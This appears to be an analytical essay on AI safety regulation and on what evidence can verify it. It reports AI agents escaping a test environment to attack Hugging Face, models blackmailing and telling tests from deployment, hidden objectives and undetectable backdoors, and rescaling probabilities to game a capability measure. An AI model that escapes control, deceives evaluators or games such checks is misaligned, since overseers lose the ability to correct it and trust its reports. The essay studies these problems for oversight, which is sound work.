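Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may well have kept its promise, but outsiders' only evidence of the further evaluations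 is Google's own statement.

The accusations against OpenAI involve California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to test for that ability.

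The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI had promised, so more evidence about its conduct would not settle this dispute, and a precise rule would have helped more than inspections.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for such legal requirements. It sets out risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found none of these tiers in the published safety reports for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after the framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the California law, SB 53, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that older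 framework and had given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

Anyone can see that the reports omit the tiers, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff assigned them without publishing them. The White House scores are limited in the same way, but now a fine of up to $1 million per violation may depend on what outsiders can't see.

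California has also sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

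OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

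Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident, the public had heard about at most a third of them. Both figures come from OpenAI, but it gave the higher one to an attorney general who can issue subpoenas. Even so, the attorney general says the company has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

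### Promises kept

Companies have also kept many of their promises. OpenAI scored 83% because the researchers found public evidence for 25 of the 30 things it had promised the White House. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements that let the US government's AI safety institute test their models. The eight companies that make image or sound models averaged 84% for labelling. The Future of Life Institute, which is critical of the whole industry, still credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models.

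Some of the changes to frameworks are also reasonable. Companies had little experience testing for the dangers their first frameworks describe, and they should revise a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's latest revision in Zhu's sample strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives a less obvious reason for loosening a promise. Under that policy, Anthropic could have had to slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds, even while its competitors carried on. Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can distort the evidence that is supposed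 to trigger it. Anthropic responded by loosening the promise, though it could also have reduced the pressure on its staff by letting someone else measure its models' capabilities.

Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell a good reason for a change from a convenient one unless companies list and justify their changes.

Critics could make these comparisons only because the companies had published their promises. Public scoring can also draw out more information. When researchers asked 14 developers to submit reports for the 2024 transparency index, the developers disclosed new information on an average of about 16 of the 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they are quicker than legislation and let policymakers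 see early versions of possible rules in practice.

But this kind of scrutiny is hardest on companies that make precise promises. xAI would have had nothing to answer for if it had promised to "consider" honesty instead of writing down a number. Legal penalties may strengthen the temptation to be vague. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher complains that the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its changelog lists the revisions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

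## Which properties do current rules demand, and which can be checked?

The laws that apply to frontier developers impose four kinds of duty, each needing different proof. If the duty is to do something, such as test a model, the proof is a record of the developer doing it. If the duty is to publish a document, anyone with a web browser can check. A duty to report truthfully is harder to check, because an inspector has to compare the document with what the developer knew when it wrote it. Compliance is hardest to prove when the duty is to achieve a result, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, because a developer can follow every procedure and still fail.

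Legislators have mostly required developers to act, publish and tell the truth. They have seldom required a result.

### Europe

*Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets out the duties of frontier developers under the EU's AI Act. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Developers must test these models by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on the model. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The requirement for "adequate" security comes closest to requiring a specific result. The duty to mitigate risks, by contrast, doesn't specify how far the risks must fall. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or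 order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The main evidence is a Model Report, which the developer prepares before releasing a model and gives to the EU's AI Office. The report must justify the developer's view that the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include all relevant test results.

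It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to see what a test looked like, but not to confirm a score. If a model did something dangerous in 5% of its answers, five random answers would all look harmless about 77% of the time.

Signatories to the Code promise to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", which comes close to requiring a result. But the developer makes that determination, using criteria it wrote itself. For the main dangers, the Code requires those criteria to include measurable levels of capability, and the developer must leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do. Even so, a developer that follows the right procedure but wrongly judges the risks acceptable has arguably kept this promise.

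Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that their human overseers can, among other things, correctly interpret the output and stop the system. This is closer to requiring a result, because it specifies what the overseers must be able to do. A researcher could check by giving them outputs with known errors and counting how many they catch. But the Act sets no pass mark, so a company and a regulator could agree on the count and still disagree about compliance.

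Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation's recitals mention delays in the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to comply and in national arrangements for assessing conformity, so the EU had set the duty before the means of proving compliance were ready.

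### California and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The law leaves most of the framework's contents to the developer. For example, the requirement to describe an approach to outside assessment doesn't clearly oblige the developer to hire an assessor. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

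SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exemption weakens the duty but makes it easier to check. Suppose a developer says its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and this turns out to be false. A court would ask what evidence the developer had when it said so, and could find the answer in test logs and emails.

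SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from releasing a dangerous model if the developer has followed its own framework and described the danger honestly. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

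Illinois has tried to fix this by requiring a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise repeats much of California's law almost word for word. The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028. As of December 2026, the law does not yet bind anyone.

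The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and take no copies. The Act doesn't make clear whether "materials" include the model itself. She then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, publication and truthful statements, and assesses its internal controls.

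An auditor with this access could establish that the developer ran the tests its framework promised, which outsiders could not do in the OpenAI cases. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the tests were good or whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The public and state officials receive a redacted copy of the report, although the law also accounts for the possibility that officials may sometimes hold an unredacted one.

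The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In Becker's model, a $1 million fine can't deter a developer that gains more than that from breaking the rule, even if the auditor is certain to catch the violation. The law therefore relies heavily on the embarrassment of a bad report.

Few other places go this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined the EU and 19 countries, none of them home to a frontier developer. None of the 19 countries had a binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions the paper found, including the EU's, were in binding law.

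### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI rules presume evidence that independent checkers can't get. They call the shortfall the audit gap, and measure it on a scale of five levels of access:

1. With behavioural access, a checker sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs.
2. With outside-the-box access, she also reads documents, such as descriptions of the training data.
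3. With grey-box access, she sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
4. With white-box access, she gets the full weights, the training data and the training process.
5. With state-embedded access, a government body uses its legal powers to examine the model.

For each set of rules, Seth and Sankarapu estimate the level of access needed for the accepted evidence (A) and the highest level that independent checkers can routinely get (V). They base V on the access that organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research group that tests frontier models, obtained under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They colour the rules green if V is at least as high as A. If V is lower, they colour them amber when a controlled form of access could close the gap, and red when closing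 it would take access that checkers don't have at scale.

They applied this to 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary standards and the companies' own safety frameworks. They rated sixteen amber and three red. The red ones were the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A United Nations resolution received no colour.

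Only Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was rated even partly green. It breaks broad principles into specific tests, such as whether a system's error rates differ between groups by more than a stated amount. Outsiders can repeat these tests with behavioural access alone. AI Verify does well because it mostly avoids claims that tests can't support. This is a strength, but it doesn't make the systems safer, and a government could get a perfect score by asking only about trivial things.

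### Does the inventory hold up?

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the colours are partly a matter of judgement, and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against primary legal texts. One of the four was SB 53, which they say has no civil penalties, but the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Seth and Sankarapu also report four red rows instead of the three in their table, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice.

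More seriously, the colours don't follow from the definition. In Seth and Sankarapu's table, eight of the amber instruments, including the Code of Practice, presume only behavioural access. Checkers already have that, so all eight should be green. Article 55 and SB 53 presume the same access, yet one is amber and the other red. The colours seem to depend instead on how far they think a law relies on claims about a model's hidden properties.

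For SB 53, that reading is strained. Seth and Sankarapu include the absence of hidden objectives among the claims "the statute requires", but SB 53 never mentions hidden objectives. It requires a developer to describe its approach and summarise its assessments. A developer could comply while stating that it cannot rule out a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say they are measuring only whether the underlying claim can be checked, not whether a developer complies with the law. But if a law doesn't require a claim, the difficulty of proving that claim isn't a gap between what the law requires and what evidence can show.

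The Code of Practice fits their argument better, though it is rated amber. Its signatories must assess the risk of people losing control of a model, and the sources of risk it lists include misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals.

The scale also puts access to documents and access to model internals in a single ranking, which doesn't work for questions about a developer's conduct. Complete test logs are enough for an auditor to confirm that the developer ran a test, but the weights alone are not.

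A narrower claim still holds, whatever the colour of any row. Readers of a published risk assessment will probably take "low risk" to mean that the model lacks dangerous tendencies. Behavioural tests can't establish this, because a model that hides such a tendency during testing can produce the same record as a model without it.

### Six properties and their evidence

A single law can demand several properties, some easy to check and others impossible, so assessing each property separately is more useful than giving the whole law one colour.

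| Property | Evidence that would settle it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a required test | Original logs tied to the exact model version, and a rerun of some of the tests | Yes, inside the company, but outsiders seldom see it |
| Bias is within a bound | Results on an agreed set of cases, using an agreed measure | Yes, for the groups and cases tested |
| A capability is present | One clear demonstration that others can repeat | Yes |
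| The weights are secure | Inspection of the defences, access records, and attempted thefts by hired attackers | Partly: it can expose weaknesses but can't rule out an unnoticed theft |
| The model has no hidden objective | A reliable way to read a model's objectives from its internal workings | No: current tools work only in narrow cases |
| The model has no catastrophic capability | Determined attempts to bring the capability out, including by retraining the model | Partly: convincing for weak models, much less so for models near the danger level |

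The wording of a demand can move a property up or down this table. "The weights are secure" is too broad to check, but the Code of Practice narrows it by requiring developers to name the attackers they intend to keep out. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft. A developer could hire such a team and see whether it succeeds. A failed attempt would be good evidence that the weights are secure against groups like this, though it wouldn't prove that every such group would fail.

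The Code also lets a developer treat a new model as safe for a particular catastrophic risk if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model that has already passed a full assessment, and if nothing else suggests that the new model is riskier. This makes sense for capabilities, since a model that is worse at every relevant task is unlikely to be better at making weapons. It would be little help with hidden objectives, because two models with identical scores could have different objectives.

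### Measurable substitutes

Narrowing a claim until it can be checked can also lead regulators to check something that is easy to measure but has little to do with the danger. Seth and Sankarapu describe three pressures in that direction: companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own industries to compete, and simple tests are easier to run. They expect that once a law accepts a simple test as proof, later laws will copy it, but they don't claim to have shown this.

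A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows the appeal of a simple measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

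A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower one. A regulator with access to the model's probabilities could calculate this cheaply on a fixed text, and anyone with the same access could repeat the check. As evidence, it is far tidier than a risk assessment.

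Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer close to the limit would have a reason to use more of it.

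A developer could game this measure by rescaling the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 80% every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. If the developer cut that probability to 40% and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens, the perplexity would double to 2.5. The model would look much weaker, but its first choice would be the same at every step. A checker who knew about this trick could reverse it, though there would be other tricks. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but that doesn't affect whether his objections are valid.

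The American laws already rely on such a substitute. In California and Illinois, a model counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan wrote in the same piece that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. If Anthropic counts operations as the laws do, SB 53 doesn't require it to publish risk assessments for those models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't easily check which models exceed the threshold.

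### Stating what the evidence can show

Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state what behavioural tests, documents and other kinds of evidence can and can't establish. They would also set one standard of proof for claims that tests can settle, such as a bound on bias, and another for claims that a model has no hidden objective.

Under this proposal, a duty to demonstrate that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon might become a duty to report the most useful help that a named team got from the model, how long the team tried, and what access it had. Readers would learn that the model can give at least that much help, and could judge how hard the team had looked. The Code of Practice already contains parts of this approach. Developers must report the limitations of their safeguards, and one way they can show that a test result carries over to the real world is to document how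 the test differed from real-world conditions.

One objection is that if a law concedes that no test can rule out a hidden objective, a developer whose model turns out to have one can say that nobody could have known. Legislators could make the remaining doubt count against the developer, for instance by requiring a larger safety margin or restricting the model's uses. Testing methods also change faster than statutes, so the descriptions would probably belong in guidance that a regulator can update.

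Seth and Sankarapu hope that examining models' internal workings will eventually provide the missing evidence. If it can't do so reproducibly, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Narrowing them would be more honest than accepting weak proof, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from a hidden objective. Regulators would still have to decide whether to allow the release of a model that might have one.

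## What can a model's behaviour prove about the model?

A hidden objective is about the hardest thing to find by watching an AI system from outside. Many other claims are much easier to check, and the best example comes from driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

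Waymo produced these figures itself and has an obvious interest in them, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes its data so others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, also did its own count. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

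Both analyses rely on Waymo for the number of miles its cars have driven. Companies don't have to report mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. But Waymo would have to have exaggerated greatly to change the conclusion. With the same number of crashes, its injury rate would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million.

The human crash rate is less certain. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The advantage also varies between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data.

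Behavioural evidence works well here because injury crashes are easy to count and common enough to measure over 271 million miles. The data also come from ordinary journeys on public streets, so nobody has to assume that a test resembles real use. But outside checks take a lot of labour. IIHS researchers had to judge from each crash report whether a human driver would have called the police. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

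A good record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three cars drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. The ban doesn't contradict the crash figures, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. A crash count also leaves out a car that enters a construction site without hitting anyone.

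Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo pools the versions because each one has fewer miles on its own, so its crash rate would be less certain.

### How many tests a rare harm needs

Waymo calls its data "unequivocal", but it doesn't yet compare fatal crashes separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. Any evidence based on counting failures has this problem when the harm is rare.

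Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester runs n independent tests that resemble those uses. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is therefore the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure.

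| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that bound allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

Even if driverless cars went 271 million miles without a fatal crash, their true rate could still be one every 90 million miles, roughly the average on American roads.

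Ten thousand clean tests are plenty if the failure is a rude answer, but a developer might want to show that its model gives out a usable recipe for a biological weapon less than once in 10 million tests, which would take about 30 million clean tests. At one test a second, they would last nearly a year. Computers can run many tests at once, but a person or an automated judge also has to check every output. If an automated judge misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n. And if the developer changes the model after test 20 million, the earlier tests are evidence only about the old version.

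Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. One way is to estimate the probability, even if it is tiny, that the model will give a harmful answer to each request in a test set. Researchers can then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict floods, to extrapolate from the riskiest requests in the test set to the riskiest ones likely to turn up among many more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to forecast how risk grows as more people use a model.

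*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tried a similar method on 7,725 requests, made up of 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each. The researchers measured the risk on a random 30% of the requests and used it to model the risk on the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the tested one, and the random split meant the two sets were bound to be similar.

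Nothing guarantees that real users' future requests will resemble the ones used in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses only a hope that past requests will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggests building test sets from earlier usage or from small trials with real users. Testers can also search for requests that make a model fail, but they may find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones by searching among the wrong kinds of request.

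### When the tests don't resemble use

The 3/n bound does not cover situations that the tests left out. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. If its owner lives in a snowy region, nearly every trip involves a condition that the tests barely covered. Waymo acknowledges this gap in its own data, which cover only cities that don't get much snow.

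Srivastava analyses models that behave safely except when the input contains some trigger, which is rare in testing and common in use. Suppose one model is always safe and another fails whenever a user writes in a certain dialect, which appears in one test input in a million but in a tenth of real requests. A set of 10,000 random tests has about a 99% chance of giving the same results for both models. A tester who sees no failures will put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000, but the second model will fail in one real request out of ten, over 300 times that bound.

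More careful statistics can't fix this. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the failure rate from such tests has an average error above a certain minimum for at least one of the two models. With these numbers, the minimum is about 2.5 percentage points. If the trigger could be anything, choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't guarantee success either. But that is a worst case, and a tester who knows something about the model's users might well think of trying dialects.

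### When the model hides something

The mismatch is most serious when the trigger is whether the model is being tested or used. A model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test would pass any number of tests it could recognise.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how little a pass can mean. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective that would make it behave dangerously. She runs a test that a model without such an objective always passes. If a model with one passes with probability q, then after a pass the chance that this model has one is

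(0.05 × q) ÷ (0.05 × q + 0.95)

If the deceptive model always passes, q is 1 and the answer is 5%, the same as where she started. If it passes one time in five, q is 0.2 and the answer is about 1%. The value of the test depends on how often it would catch a deceptive model, so adding questions helps only if they make it more likely to catch one.

Repeating a test helps less than running an independent one, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise a similar one. Passing two independent tests with q at 0.2 would bring the chance down to about 0.2%, but a second pass on a similar test may add almost nothing.

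The answer also depends on the regulator's starting estimate, which no test supplies. If she had started at 50%, a pass with q at 0.2 would have lowered her estimate to about 17%. Two competent people can therefore look at the same clean record and disagree about whether to release the model.

There is good reason to think that q is rising for some tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before a model is released. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues of AI agents whose goals conflicted with their instructions or circumstances. Models from several developers resorted to behaviour such as blackmail, and the models distinguished tests from real deployment.

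A model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, just as a student who knows she is sitting an exam may still give her honest answers. Recognition reduces the value of a test only if it changes the model's behaviour. To measure that change, testers need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Tests built from real usage should help, since they contain fewer clues that they are tests.

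### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a much stronger limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed that whoever trains a model that sorts inputs into categories can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret signal in the input, that outsiders can't find by querying the model. Even outsiders who have the original model for comparison couldn't feasibly find a single input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, because the secret signal works like a signature that only the holder of a key can produce.

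It follows that no programme of questions and answers, however long, can establish in general that a model has no backdoor.

The theorem concerns someone who plants a backdoor on purpose and uses cryptography to hide it. It doesn't imply that any model on the market has such a backdoor, or that ordinary training produces one by accident. If training accidentally gave a model a harmful behaviour, the trigger would have no cryptographic protection and might be fairly easy to find. Other kinds of evidence can also still help. An inspector who could read the model's weights might notice the basic kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and her co-authors also built backdoors that survive such an inspection, but only for certain simple kinds of model. Against a dishonest trainer, evidence about how the developer trained the model may be more useful than further tests of the finished product.

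### What models say and what they do

Asking a model about its own rules is easier than testing its behaviour, but the model may not follow the rules it states, just as a company may not follow its safety framework. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models' stated rules with their behaviour. For each of 45 kinds of harmful request, such as religious proselytising, Mittal asked the model five questions about its policy, including when it would make exceptions. A second model sorted the answers into types of rule. In separate conversations, Mittal then gave the models test requests and counted how often they did what their rules implied. The study collected 47,496 observations.

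OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, followed the rules it gave for its own behaviour 80% of the time. That score leaves out 13 of the 45 categories, where its answers were too vague to test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed its own rules about 55% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B about 25%. The two lowest-scoring models had given the strictest rules, with refusal without exception in 76% of categories for DeepSeek and 80% for Llama. DeepSeek's rules included refusing every request for religious proselytising, but it complied with all of them.

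Much of the gap appeared on reworded requests, and the benchmark Mittal used included 9,000 of them. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 23% of the reworded versions, and DeepSeek's rate fell from 66% to 14%. The wording of a request heavily affected how these models behaved, even though a stated rule usually concerns its content.

The exact scores may be inaccurate. Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 as an external judge, but it was one of the four models under study. The study also counted a substantial answer as compliance if it contained none of 48 set phrases, so it could have missed unusually worded refusals. But the plain requests alone show a gap. Llama refused 56% of them, and it would have refused at least 80% if it had refused every request in 80% of the categories. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

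None of this has to involve deceit, since a model may simply describe itself inaccurately. Mittal notes that the method captures the policy a model will state but gives no access to whatever produces its refusals.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can reveal more than a direct question would. But training can make this evidence unreliable. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning would see an improvement either way.

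How far an outsider can trust a model's written reasoning therefore depends on how the developer trained the model. She can't learn that from the reasoning, so she would need the developer's training records.

### Looking inside the model

The numbers a model computes while producing an output might show whether it is hiding something, even if the output can't. Researchers call the study of these numbers interpretability. One of its simplest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property, such as dishonesty, from these numbers.

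Some probe results are impressive. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes distinguished honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with scores between 0.96 and 0.999. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random deceptive answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 would be guessing. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another study they cite, probes on reasoning models detected a sharp drop in an internal tendency to refuse a request, which was not visible in the output. The drop came partway through the reasoning, before the model answered.

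Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most of a probe's flags can be wrong if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them would also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. People could use such a probe to choose which answers to examine, but a flag alone couldn't prove that a model had been deceptive.

A negative result from the probe is harder to interpret. The probe in these experiments detects deceptive answers, but a model with a hidden objective may have no reason to deceive anyone during the test, so there may be nothing to detect. Srivastava shows mathematically that a good enough probe for the trigger itself would let a checker estimate the risk in use, but the checker may also need examples of real use.

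Researchers at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game that came closer to the real problem. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to the training data. This is evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective. But if the weaker team lacked both the tools and the data, the game can't show how much of the difference came from the tools.

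Finding a planted objective also differs from showing that a model has none. If auditors search and find nothing, the value of the search again depends on q, the chance that a deceptive model would get through. Researchers could measure q with games like this one, by planting objectives in many models and counting how many the auditors miss. The result would hold for planted objectives, but an objective that emerged during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

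### A proposed trial

Seth and Sankarapu suggest adding internal evidence to the voluntary tests that outside organisations already run. Their pilot has six parts.

The developer begins with a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It supports the claim with refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence. First, a linear probe must predict from the model's internal activity whether a request falls under the claim. Second, the developer must identify components that cause the refusals, by showing that refusals drop when those components are disabled. Third, it must compare the model before and after safety training to show that this mechanism appeared during that training.

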